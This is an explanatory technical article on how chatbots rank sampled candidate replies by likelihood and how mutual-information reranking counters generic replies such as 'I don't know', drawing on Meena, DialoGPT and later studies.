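# Ranking candidate replies by language-model likelihood, and what the selection does to conversation

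## Generating several replies and ranking them by likelihood

A conversational system built on a language model can write several complete replies to a message, called candidate replies, and send only one. Ranking the candidates by likelihood takes little extra computation, because the model already assigns a probability to everything it writes. The system compares these probabilities and sends the candidate with the highest one.

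*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot that drew twenty replies to each message at random and sent the most likely one. Its developers called this procedure sample-and-rank. OpenAI's *Create completion* page documents a similar option, "best_of", which generates up to twenty texts and returns the one with the highest log probability per token. The option belongs to an interface for three older models, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives their shutdown date as 28 September 2026.

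### Tokens, temperature and search

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the conversation so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The reply ends when the system draws a special end token.

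A setting called temperature changes the odds of each draw. If $z_i$ is the model's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's probabilities are unchanged. For example, if the reply so far is "That sounds", the only possible continuations might be "like" at 50%, "amazing" at 30% and "exhausting" at 20%. At $T = 0.5$ these probabilities become 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%, and at $T = 2$ they become 41.5%, 32.2% and 26.3%. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that high temperatures in Meena favoured tokens that are rare in context, such as relevant names, but risked producing more wrong ones. Low temperatures favoured articles, prepositions and other common words, which are safer but less specific.

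Random draws can pick absurd tokens from the tail of the distribution. Most tokens in a vocabulary would be absurd at any given point in a sentence, and although each has a tiny probability, their combined probability can be substantial. Top-k sampling limits each draw to the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Common values of $k$ are 10, 20 and 50, according to Zettlemoyer's University of Washington course slides, *Natural Language Generation*, with smaller values giving safer and more generic text.

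Beam search looks for a very likely reply without random sampling. At each step it extends every partial reply it has kept with every possible token, then keeps only the few highest-scoring results. In Zettlemoyer's example, a sentence begins with "The", and the model gives "great" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 as the next word. The most likely word after "great" is "woman", at 0.4, and after "dog" it is "has", at 0.9. A greedy search, which takes the single most probable token each time, picks "great" and then "woman", with a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam search that keeps two partial sentences also keeps "The dog" after the first step, so it finds "The dog has", at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

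### Two scores for a whole reply

The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so in practice everyone adds logarithms. For a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a conversation $x$, the total log-likelihood is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

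This sum should include the end token. Without it, the score for "Nice!" would also cover every longer reply that begins with "Nice!".

No probability exceeds one, so each token's log-probability is at most zero, and adding a token never raises the total. Long replies therefore start at a disadvantage. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens, which gives the mean log-likelihood. Perplexity, the standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, is $e$ raised to minus this mean. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) points out that choosing the lowest perplexity is therefore equivalent to choosing the highest mean.

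Both scores are still in use. OpenAI's option ranked by the mean, while Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, define likelihood ranking by the total, the probability of the whole sequence. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a study of models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers, uses the mean as its primary baseline because dividing by length is common practice, but also includes the total because it performed strongly.

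Older evidence is also mixed. In *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's GPT-3 answered multiple-choice questions by selecting the option with the best score. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a passage, the largest GPT-3 got 57.6% right with the total and 77.2% with the mean. On a set of easy school science questions, the total did better, with 73.5% right compared with 67.0% for the mean. Which score works better seems to depend on the kind of options.

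### Why write more than one reply

A single random draw may be bad. One unlucky early token can make a whole reply silly, because every later token has to continue from it. Zettlemoyer presents ranking as the solution, which means drawing 10, 20 or 50 texts from the same input, scoring them, and keeping the best.

The draws are independent, so a server can run them in parallel, and the user need not wait twenty times as long for twenty candidates. In vLLM, a widely used package for running language models, one parameter sets how many outputs to generate per prompt, and another returns the log-probability of each token drawn. More candidates still take more computation, and OpenAI warns that its option can quickly use up a customer's token quota. The system also can't show the user the first words of a reply until it has chosen which reply to send, which is why OpenAI's option doesn't allow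 streaming.

Scoring the replies adds almost no computation. The model already computed the token probabilities when it drew the tokens, so ranking takes only some addition and perhaps a division. Kang and colleagues contrast this with a reward model, a separate model that learns to rate replies from human choices between them. A reward model needs its own training and often as many parameters as the model that writes the replies.

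### Three replies about Lisbon

In an invented example that illustrates the two scores, a user writes "I just got back from a week in Lisbon" and the system generates three candidate replies.

| | Candidate reply | Tokens | Total | Mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Nice!" | 3 | −3.5 | −1.17 | 3.0% |
| B | "That sounds like so much fun!" | 8 | −4.8 | −0.60 | 0.82% |
| C | "Did you find a really good place for custard tarts?" | 12 | −12.0 | −1.00 | 0.0006% |

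The token counts include punctuation and the end token. A ranks first by total because it has only three tokens, although they are on average the hardest to predict of the three replies. B is longer but ranks first by mean, because the rest of the reply is very easy to predict after "That sounds like". B is also generic and would fit a trip to Oslo, a new job or a cousin's wedding.

C is the only candidate that takes up anything about Lisbon, but it ranks first on neither score. To see why, suppose its twelve tokens have these log-probabilities: "Did" −1.8, "you" −0.1, "find" −2.2, "a" −0.5, "really" −1.9, "good" −0.3, "place" −0.9, "for" −0.8, "custard" −3.2, and −0.1 each for "tarts", the question mark and the end token. Four words account for three quarters of the total. "Custard" alone has a log-probability almost as low as the total for reply A. It makes the reply specific to Lisbon,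 and a word that does that can hardly also be one the model would expect after any message.

vLLM's beam search allows a compromise between the scores. It divides the total by the number of tokens raised to an adjustable power, where 0 gives the total and 1, the default, gives the mean. Among the Lisbon replies, A ranks first for powers below about 0.32, B from there to about 2.26, and C above that. Powers high enough to favor C would mostly reward length, so they would help a bad long reply just as much.

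Even the ordinary mean, which corrects the total's bias toward short replies, can favor longer ones. Adding a token raises the mean whenever that token's log-probability is above the mean so far, so predictable padding improves a reply's score. In reply C, the nine tokens up to "custard" average −1.30, and the three near-certain tokens after it raise the average to −1.00. Long texts show a similar effect on a larger scale. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reports that after about the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by roughly 0.15 for every ten further tokens. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) used one model to score text from four others and found that the mean rose with the length of the response. Kang and colleagues saw the same tendency in a Llama model's answers to mathematics problems. These findings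 come largely from long worked solutions, where earlier steps can make later ones easier to predict, and the effect is probably weaker in a chat reply of a dozen tokens.

### One meaning, many wordings

The Lisbon table compares exact strings. C is one of many ways to ask about the food, along with "Did you try the custard tarts?" and "How were the pastéis de nata?", and the model divides the probability of asking about food among all of them. There are far fewer ways to say "Nice!", so the probability of that reaction is split among fewer strings.

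Some arithmetic makes the point. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to ask this user about the food, and that on average each is as probable as C, at about 0.0006%. Together they have a probability of about 6%, twice that of "Nice!". A system that sends a single random draw will then ask about the food twice as often as it says "Nice!". A system that ranks exact replies by their total will put "Nice!" above a typical food question every time, since that question has less than a four-thousandth of its probability. **The model can favour a meaning while ranking every single wording of it low.**

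Holtzman and colleagues named this effect surface form competition. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed. A language model also assigns probability to "Bathtub", a far more common word that isn't on the list, which leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 has to name the most populous nation in North America. It scores "USA" above "Canada", but it scores "Canada" above "U.S. of A." because that spelling is rare. Holtzman and colleagues also note that generic answers such as "I don't know" often receive high probability.

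Taking the mean reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Where a sentence could continue in several ways, the probability of the next token is divided among them, which lowers the mean as well as the total. A stock phrase has few likely continuations after its first word or two, and often few alternatives even at the start. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* found unusually high probabilities for the first tokens of answers and attributed this to familiar openings such as "To solve this problem".

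In multiple-choice tests, the competition sometimes does no damage. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the probability of all synonyms of the listed answers minus the probability of the listed answers. It also shows that the loss can't matter if the probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed options. Open conversation has no such guarantee. In the Lisbon example, the gap between A and B is about 2 percentage points, while some 96% of the probability lies on replies outside the table.

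Ideally, the ranking would add up the probabilities of all wordings of each meaning and compare the sums, but a chat reply has too many possible wordings to list. A more practical correction is the mutual-information score, which penalizes replies that are likely in any conversation.

### How hard the selection presses

Likelihood ranking becomes a stricter filter as the number of candidates grows, from mild with two or three to severe with hundreds. A short derivation quantifies the effect.

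Take a small fraction $q$, say 5%, and call a reply "top-$q$" if its score is among the highest 5% of what the model would produce over very many random draws. A single draw falls outside this group with probability $1-q$. The draws are independent, so all $N$ of them fall outside it with probability $(1-q)^N$. If even one falls inside, the system will send a top-$q$ reply, because it sends the highest scorer. Setting ties aside, the probability that the chosen reply is top-$q$ is therefore

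$$1-(1-q)^N$$

| Number of replies, N | Chosen reply is in the top 5% | Chosen reply is in the top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 9.5% |
| 400 | over 99.99% | 86.5% |

With 20 draws, the user is more likely than not to see a reply from the top 5% of the distribution by likelihood. With 400, the user will almost always see one from about the top 0.5%. The formula holds for any score, whether or not a high score is a good thing. Drawing more candidates helps if the score tracks quality, but if the score has a fault, it makes the user more likely to see a reply that scores high because of that fault.

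The Lisbon replies illustrate this for ranking by total likelihood. "Nice!" has a 3% chance on each draw, so it has a 46% chance of appearing among twenty candidates and is practically certain to appear among 400. When it appears, it outranks every less likely reply. The exact wording of C has about one chance in 400 of appearing among 400 candidates, and it would not be selected if it did. Zenn and Geiping note that as $N$ grows without limit, this kind of ranking returns the single most probable sequence, which is also what beam search is designed to find. Sample-and-rank with a moderate $N$ stops well short of that, which may be part of its appeal.

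### Two claims about likelihood

There is good evidence that models that predict human text better also converse better. People often use this evidence to support likelihood ranking, which depends on a separate claim that when one model generates several replies to the same message, the likelier reply is better.

The best-known evidence that models with lower perplexity converse better comes from the chatbot Meena. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of it and measured each one's perplexity on conversations between people. Crowd workers then chatted with the versions and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the combined score. However, every version used the same procedure for choosing its replies, so the comparison can't show whether that procedure was good. *Recipes for building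 an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) found that two models with equal perplexity can give very different results if they generate their replies differently.

The two claims are easy to confuse, partly because the word "perplexity" is used in both settings. Researchers compare models by their perplexity on text that people wrote, but a system that ranks candidates computes perplexity on the model's own replies, where a low value means only that the model assigned the reply a high probability.

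The claim about replies also does not follow from the claim about models. If 3% of people would answer the Lisbon message with exactly "Nice!", and no other exact reply is as common, then a model that predicts human replies perfectly would give "Nice!" a probability of 3% and rank it first by total log-likelihood. A reply drawn at random from this model would be as good, on average, as a reply from a random person, but the top-ranked reply would always be "Nice!". Better prediction does not prevent this, because "Nice!" is the most common reply.

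Zenn and Geiping tested a similar claim about correctness rather than conversational quality. They gave models from the Qwen and Olmo families questions in mathematics, science, medicine and programming, along with instructions to follow, and compared the probability of each answer with whether it was right. Across different questions, more probable answers were often more accurate, especially in mathematics. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlations were scattered evenly around zero, except on one set of mathematics problems, where their average was positive. So a model's probabilities may help separate easy questions from hard ones but be of little use for choosing among answers to the same question. This is indirect evidence about chat, because a remark about a holiday isn't right or wrong in the way an answer to a science question is, but the study does compare candidates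 for the same prompt, as a system that ranks replies would.

Ranking by likelihood may still help. A randomly sampled reply sometimes contradicts itself or trails off into nonsense. Such replies usually contain tokens to which the model assigned low probability, so ranking can filter them out. A dull reply that makes sense may well be better than a single random draw, at least while the model still makes many mistakes and there are few candidates.

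## The "I don't know" problem and ranking by mutual information

About five years before Meena, researchers had noticed that ranking by likelihood favours dull replies. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network on 20 million pairs of neighbouring lines from film subtitles to predict each line from the one before. They then ran a beam search that kept 200 partial replies at each step, and ranked the finished replies by mean log-likelihood. The results for two simple questions were as follows.

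| Reply to "What are you doing?" | Mean | Reply to "How old are you?" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | −0.86 | "I don't know." | −0.79 |
| "I don't know!" | −1.03 | "I'm fine." | −1.06 |
| "Nothing." | −1.06 | "I'm all right." | −1.17 |
| "Get out of the way." | −1.09 | "I'm not sure." | −1.17 |
| "I'm going home." | −1.09 | "Twenty-five." | −1.64 |
| "I'm talking to you." | −1.10 | "Eight." | −1.71 |

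The first four rows are the model's top replies. Li and colleagues picked the last two by hand from further down the lists to show that the model also produced more specific replies. It produced ages, but ranked them far below "I'm fine", which answers a different question. "I don't know" also came first for "What is your name?".

On a test set of film dialogue, four replies made up 32% of the system's output: "Oh my god", "I don't know", a longer version ending in "what you are talking about", and a stock line rejecting something as a bad idea. In the training subtitles, only 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". Li and colleagues call that a high rate for such varied material, but it is far below the 32% for the four replies combined. As with "Nice!" in the Lisbon example, always sending the top-ranked reply made a fairly common phrase much more common in the output.

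### Why frequent replies win

"I don't know" can follow almost any question, so it appears in the training data after thousands of unrelated messages. An informative reply fits only a few messages, and many other replies would fit those messages just as well.

As with the Lisbon food questions, the model divides the probability of an informative answer among many strings. Suppose that 2% of people asked their age say "I don't know" and 98% give a number. With perhaps 60 plausible ages and three common ways to state each one, each string gets about 0.5%, so "I don't know" ranks first by total log-likelihood.

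The Stanford dissertation *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) observes that dull replies are all alike, while diverse replies vary in different ways. Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, describe the most likely reply as in effect a "consensus response" of the people in the training data.

Scarce data probably make the bias worse. In the 2015 experiments, the model gave sensible replies to simple messages such as "How are you doing?" but more stock phrases as the messages became more complex. The training data contain few examples similar to an unusual message, so the model can't predict well which specific reply would suit it, but they contain plenty of evidence about which replies are common in general.

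Researchers can test a model for this preference without running a search. Khayrallah (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, proposes comparing the model's score for "I don't know" with its score for the reply that actually followed each message in the training data. If "I don't know" scores higher, the fault is in the model's probabilities, not in the search. Khayrallah criticises earlier work for trying to fix the problem without analysing it, which left it unclear whether a better system had overcome this fault or a different one.

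### An attempt at a proof

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the preference mathematically. A universal reply, in their terms, is one that answers a great many messages. They split the log-likelihood of a reply into two parts, one for choosing its words and one for putting them in order. If $S(y)$ is the set of words in reply $y$, then

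$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P(S(y) \mid x) + \log P(y \mid S(y), x)$$

Wu and colleagues illustrate the choice of words with the message "I would add Metropolis to the list". People might reply by praising the film, mentioning its director or asking whether it is based on a book. These replies share few words beyond ones like "I" and "film", whereas two French translations of the message are almost identical. Wu and colleagues argue that when replies vary this much, a model does best by giving each word a probability in line with its frequency, which favours common words. They also argue that if a message has $K$ good replies, the probability of each one can't be much above $1/K$.

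The argument about word order rests on three assumptions:

- A universal reply consists entirely of very frequent words, roughly the top thousand.
- The number of messages it answers grows in proportion to the training data, so the reply gives almost no clue to the message before it.
- Any other reply answers about as many different messages as a message has different replies, which is the small number $K$.

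They conclude from these that universal replies take nearly all the probability for a given set of words, and that the model then orders its words for fluency, with little influence from the message.

The $1/K$ limit is sound for equally likely replies, and is the same point as the one about ages. The claim about common words is weaker because it depends on the words of a reply being independent of each other. A real model predicts each word from the ones before it, so "director" can be very likely after "Fritz is really a good", however rare it is overall. Frequent words also don't make a frequent reply. "Did you find a really good place to eat?" contains only common words but suits few messages.

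The training data give mixed support. Wu and colleagues used 5,982,868 pairs of messages and replies from a Chinese social network, with 4,499,176 distinct replies, so each reply occurred 1.33 times on average. These totals imply that at least half of the pairs have a reply that occurs only once, so universal replies, counted as exact strings, can cover at most half of the corpus. 70% of the messages had just one recorded reply and 24% had two. That puts $K$ close to 1, the value they give for translation, where they say the problem doesn't arise. The argument could still work if $K$ counted the replies to all similar messages, but their figures don't measure that.

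The step about word order is also mistaken, because the derivation first treats $S(y)$ as the exact set of words in the reply and later counts every reply that uses only some of those words. One of the Metropolis replies is "Fritz is really a good director, I like his film". If a reply must use exactly these words, "Really good" is not a possible ordering of them, because it leaves out "Fritz", "director" and the rest. Universal replies then get no probability, rather than nearly all of it. The message may well have little effect on word order once the exact words are fixed, but then word order can't explain why universal replies are favoured.

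Other explanations don't depend on frequency. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) review several, including that the model has too little randomness and that the message has too little influence on the later words of the reply. They also propose over-confidence as a cause. In a model they trained, the highest token probability tended to grow as a generic reply went on, so that an early bad choice led to worse ones. They showed this for a single input and had not yet tested their proposed fix, a training penalty on overly confident predictions. Over-confidence could easily occur alongside the frequency effect.

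### Deriving the mutual-information score

Li and colleagues' remedy was to rank replies by how much the message raises their probability. The pointwise mutual information of a message $x$ and a reply $y$ compares the probability of the pair with what it would be if the two had nothing to do with each other:

$$\log \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Since $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the message cancels, which leaves

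$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the unconditional probability of the reply, meaning its probability when the model has no message to go on. A reply that is equally likely with and without the message scores zero. Li and colleagues added a weight $\lambda$ to control how heavily the score penalizes generic replies:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log P(y)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary ranking by total log-likelihood, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the full mutual information.

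Suppose the Lisbon replies also have unconditional log-likelihoods of −4.0 for "Nice!", −5.5 for "That sounds like so much fun!" and −20.0 for the question about custard tarts.

| | With the message | Without it | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "Nice!" | −3.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| B, "so much fun!" | −4.8 | −5.5 | −2.05 | 0.7 |
| C, custard tarts | −12.0 | −20.0 | −2.0 | 8.0 |

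At weight 1, C wins easily. Its score of 8.0 means that the message makes this question $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times as likely as it would otherwise be. The message makes "Nice!" only 1.6 times as likely. A and C tie when $-3.5 + 4\lambda = -12 + 20\lambda$, at a weight of about 0.53, and A wins below that. B doesn't come first at any weight from 0 to 1.

Bayes' theorem gives another way to compute the same ranking. It states that $\log P(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + \log P(x) - \log P(x \mid y)$. Substituting this into the weighted score gives

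$$(1-\lambda)\log P(y \mid x) + \lambda \log P(x \mid y) - \lambda \log P(x)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking can ignore it. The remaining terms mix the ordinary likelihood of the reply with the likelihood of the message given the reply. This second likelihood measures how well one could guess the message from the reply alone. For example, a message about a week in Lisbon is much easier to guess from a question about custard tarts than from "Nice!".

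To check this on the example, suppose the Lisbon message has an unconditional log-likelihood of −30. Its log-likelihood given each reply is then −29.5 for A, −29.3 for B and −22.0 for C. At weight 0.5, the mixture is −16.5 for A, −17.05 for B and −17.0 for C. Each figure is 15 below the one in the table, so the order is the same.

The two formulas would always agree if the probabilities were perfect. In practice, different networks estimate the terms and make different errors, so the formulas can disagree. Li and colleagues called the formula that subtracts the unconditional likelihood MMI-antiLM, short for "maximum mutual information" and "anti-language model". They called the one that adds the likelihood of the message MMI-bidi, because it predicts in both directions.

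### Garbled output, reranking and length

MMI-antiLM tends to produce ungrammatical replies. Rewriting the score shows why:

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \log P(y) = \text{mutual information} + (1-\lambda)\log P(y)$$

The last term is the only one that penalizes a reply just for being bad English, and it is zero at weight 1. For example, if the jumble "Tarts custard Lisbon did good" has a log-likelihood of −45 with the message and −54 without it, it scores 9.0 at weight 1 and beats C. At weight 0.9 it scores 3.6 and loses to C, which scores 6.0.

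Li and colleagues found that the model still selected ungrammatical replies with a weight below 1, though they had expected such a weight to solve the problem. The ordinary likelihood had not penalized these replies enough. They therefore subtracted the unconditional log-likelihood of only the first few words. They reasoned that the opening words largely determine the rest of a reply, and they had noticed that the ungrammatical stretches tended to come late in long sentences. Beam search can also apply this version while it builds the reply word by word.

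MMI-bidi can't work that way, because the likelihood of the message given the reply can't be computed until the reply is complete. So Li and colleagues generated a long list of candidates by ordinary likelihood and then reranked it. Reranking requires a second model, trained on the same pairs with messages and replies swapped. The candidates are mostly grammatical because they come from an ordinary search.

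Both versions also need a correction for length, since they start from total log-likelihoods. Li and colleagues added a fixed bonus for every word in the reply and tuned the weights automatically to maximize the BLEU score on a development set. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with replies that people wrote. A rambling reply gets the same bonus per word as a good one.

Jiang and de Rijke call the theory behind the method elegant but object that a beam of 200 makes generating replies much slower than with the basic model, and that the reversed model requires extra training. But Li and colleagues found that using a beam of 20 lowered BLEU only slightly, partly because it still gave lists of 173 candidates on average.

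### Results on Twitter and film dialogue

The table gives each system's BLEU score, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the number of different words it generated as a share of all its words.

| Ranking | Twitter: BLEU | Twitter: different words | Films: BLEU | Films: different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 4.31 | 2.3% | 1.28 | 0.56% |
| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 3.3% | 1.74 | 1.84% |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 5.1% | 1.44 | 1.03% |

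Both corrections improved both measures on both datasets. The share of different two-word sequences on Twitter rose even more, from 10.7% to 27.0% with MMI-bidi. The BLEU scores look very low, but a conversation has so many reasonable replies that even people rarely match each other's wording. In Li and colleagues' persona study, human replies on the same Twitter test set scored only 6.08, with one fewer reference reply to match against.

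Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a BLEU score for MMI-bidi of 5.22 in the main results but 5.90 in the comparison of beam sizes, and it reports the rise from 1.28 to 1.44 as 28.2%, though the correct figure is 12.5%. These discrepancies don't change which method did best.

A bigger concern is that the tests favoured specific replies by design. The Twitter conversations were chosen partly for how interesting they were, so dull replies tended to lose marks. The film test set contained only messages and replies of 6 to 18 words, so a bare "I don't know" couldn't be a reference reply. Li and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare systems on 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair of replies, and told them to prefer the reply that was more specific to the conversation. MMI-bidi beat the likelihood baseline by an average of 0.11 per comparison, with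 a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.14. This is good evidence that its replies were more specific, but weaker evidence that people would rather talk to it. In a separate test without the instruction, judges gave MMI-bidi 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality, but nobody rated the baseline the same way.

An older system based on machine translation used a larger share of different words (9.8%) than MMI-bidi but lost to it by 0.29 in the judges' ratings, so variety alone wasn't enough to please them.

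Individual replies show both the benefit and the limits of the correction. The baseline answered "How much time do you have here?" with "I don't know", while MMI-antiLM answered "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." MMI-antiLM answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world", which is less generic than the baseline's reply but hardly more relevant. With the correction, the top three replies to "How old are you?" were "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four" and "Long".

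### When the list holds nothing better

Reranking can't produce a good reply if the list doesn't contain one. Without C in the Lisbon list, the correction at weight 1 would have selected "That sounds like so much fun!", which is longer than "Nice!" but just as generic.

MMI-bidi did better on Twitter and MMI-antiLM did better on films, probably because MMI-antiLM could steer the search away from stock phrases at the first word, while MMI-bidi had to choose from the candidates the search had kept. Li and colleagues found that the film model's candidates were already conservative and uninteresting before reranking.

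Even a long list of candidates may contain few real alternatives. *Teaching Machines to Converse* notes that the candidates from a beam search often differ only in punctuation or small changes of word form, as "I don't know." and "I don't know!" do. The dissertation proposes ranking the extensions of each partial reply among themselves and penalizing the lower-ranked ones. For example, if the search has kept "he" and "it", it ranks "he is" against "he has", and "it is" against "it has". The penalty makes it less likely that all the replies the search keeps will start the same way.

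Wu and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from mutual-information ranking than Li and colleagues had. Three annotators judged ten replies to each of 100 messages. They rated 27.0% of the baseline's replies as relevant and informative, compared with 28.2% with mutual-information ranking. A change in training, which penalized the model whenever a random reply from the data scored too close to the true one, raised the figure to 36.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that the problem comes from what the model learns and that ranking can do little to fix it. However, their beam size was only 10, which would have left few candidates to rank.

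### Later dialogue systems

The 2016 persona study gave a model information about the speaker to prevent contradictions such as living in Los Angeles in one reply and Madrid in the next. It also reranked candidate replies by mutual information, with a length term. On its Twitter data, reranking alone raised the ordinary model's BLEU score from 0.92 to 1.41, adding speaker information alone raised it to 1.12, and combining the two raised it to 1.66.

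Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) applied the idea in *DialoGPT* to a much stronger Microsoft model, trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges. For each message, they drew 16 replies by top-k sampling and chose the one that made the message most likely under a reversed model. This is MMI-bidi at weight 1, so the ordinary likelihood no longer counts in the ranking. It still determines which replies are sampled, which keeps out most of the gibberish.

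Crowd workers then compared replies to 2,000 Reddit messages. They judged the reranked replies more relevant than those of the same model without reranking, by 52% to 40%, and both more informative and more human-like, by 54% to 41%. These judges weren't told to reward specific replies in every comparison, so the result is more convincing than the one from 2015. But it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, because the version without reranking seems to have picked the most probable token at each step, so the two versions also differed in sampling. The reranked replies were also longer, averaging 17.2 words compared with 12.2.

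BLEU ranked the methods in the opposite order from the human judges. Beam search scored 7.92, the plain model 4.56 and reranking 3.94 on the version of BLEU that counts sequences of up to four words. The judges preferred the plain model to beam search by 50% to 40% on relevance, and they preferred reranking to the plain model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to find the most likely reply produces something close to the average of all possible replies, which overlaps well with many reference replies. If so, BLEU may give higher scores to the same kind of average reply that makes likelihood ranking dull.

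Zhang and colleagues tried training the model to maximize the likelihood of the message given its reply, and the model soon learned to repeat the message, because repetition makes the message very easy to predict. Reranking 16 ordinary samples is much safer, because a reply that merely repeats the message can win only if it happens to be among the samples.

More recent work estimates mutual information without multiplying token probabilities. In *PMIScore*, Guo, Huang and Kong (2026) train a small network to tell real pairs of conversation and reply from mismatched ones, using a language model's internal representation of the text. They chose the training objective so that, with enough data, the network's output approaches the mutual information. A generic reply should score near zero. A reply about traffic to someone who says their presentation was a disaster can score below zero, because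 that message makes the reply less likely than usual.

Guo and colleagues' score agreed better with human ratings of relevance than the other methods they tried, in both English and Chinese. But they used it only to evaluate conversations and left generating replies with it for later work. They also expect a reply that copies the message to score low, whereas such replies scored high in the DialoGPT training.

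### Ranking customer-service replies in 2026

A test from October 2026 suggests that the correction still makes a large difference with newer models. In *System X*, Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026) built a small customer-service model that chooses between taking an action, such as cancelling an order, and writing a reply. They tested how well it ranks replies on 500 turns from customer-service dialogues, with the human agent's actual reply included in each set of 100 candidates. Random guessing would rank the actual reply first 1% of the time.

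| How often the true utterance ranked | Mean log-likelihood | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.2% | 15.0% |
| In the top 5 | 12.2% | 36.2% |
| In the top 10 | 22.0% | 49.4% |

These figures come from System X+, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. Ranking by mean log-likelihood put the true utterance first in 11 of the 500 turns, and the corrected ranking put it first in 75. Bukhari and colleagues report that raw likelihood strongly favoured lines such as "is there anything else I can help you with?", which an agent could say in nearly any conversation.

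The mutual-information score used total log-likelihoods and the uncorrected score used the mean, so some of the gap could come from that difference rather than from the correction. System X+ had also trained on other dialogues from the same collection. Without any of this training, the underlying model with the correction ranked the true utterance first 7.2% of the time.

The correction was also simpler to compute than in 2015. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same model twice, once with the real conversation and once with an empty one, and subtracted the results. They needed neither a reversed model nor a separate language model, which removes part of Jiang and de Rijke's objection.

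A larger version with 1.7 billion parameters and different training data reached 17.6%. Models trained specifically to pick the right utterance had reached about 22% on the full test set, under a somewhat different procedure. All the candidates were lines written by human agents, so the ranking never had to reject gibberish. Likelihood is most useful for rejecting gibberish, which a chatbot has to do when it ranks its own samples.

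## Meena: the likeliest of twenty samples

In January 2020 Google presented Meena, a chatbot that ranked its own samples by likelihood, with no correction for generic replies. It outscored every other chatbot in Google's comparison, so it is probably the most favorable example of likelihood ranking so far.

Meena is a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters. Google trained it on 867 million examples from public social media conversations, each pairing a reply with up to seven earlier turns. Adiwardana and colleagues knew about the "I don't know" problem and about reranking, but argued that a model that predicts human replies well enough can do without elaborate remedies. In their main experiments, Meena drew its twenty candidates at a temperature of 0.88, which changes the odds only a little. For the three continuations of "That sounds" in the earlier example, it turns probabilities of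 50%, 30% and 20% into 52.3%, 29.3% and 18.5%. The candidates therefore stay nearly as varied as the model's own predictions, and the ranking can then discard the bad ones.

The training data may have helped too. Google deleted messages that appeared more than 100 times, single-token messages, and all replies beneath a deleted message. In a collection that size, a bare "I don't know" must have appeared far more than 100 times, so the model had little chance to learn it as a complete reply. The film subtitles used in 2015 still contained such lines. Adiwardana and colleagues mention the deletions only as a way to improve quality and didn't test how Meena would have ranked its replies without them, so Meena is not a clean test of likelihood ranking on ordinary conversation data.

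### Sensible and specific

Google's crowd workers answered up to two yes-or-no questions about each reply. The first was whether it made sense in the conversation, and they answered no if it was illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If it made sense, they then judged whether it was specific to the conversation. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) gives the example of replies to "I love tennis". "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The final score, which Google called the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

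Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot to show why one question isn't enough. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". The table compares it with DialoGPT and with people who replied to the same messages.

| | Sensible | Specific | Average | Specific, as a share of sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% | 63% |
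| People | 94% | 69% | 82% | 73% |

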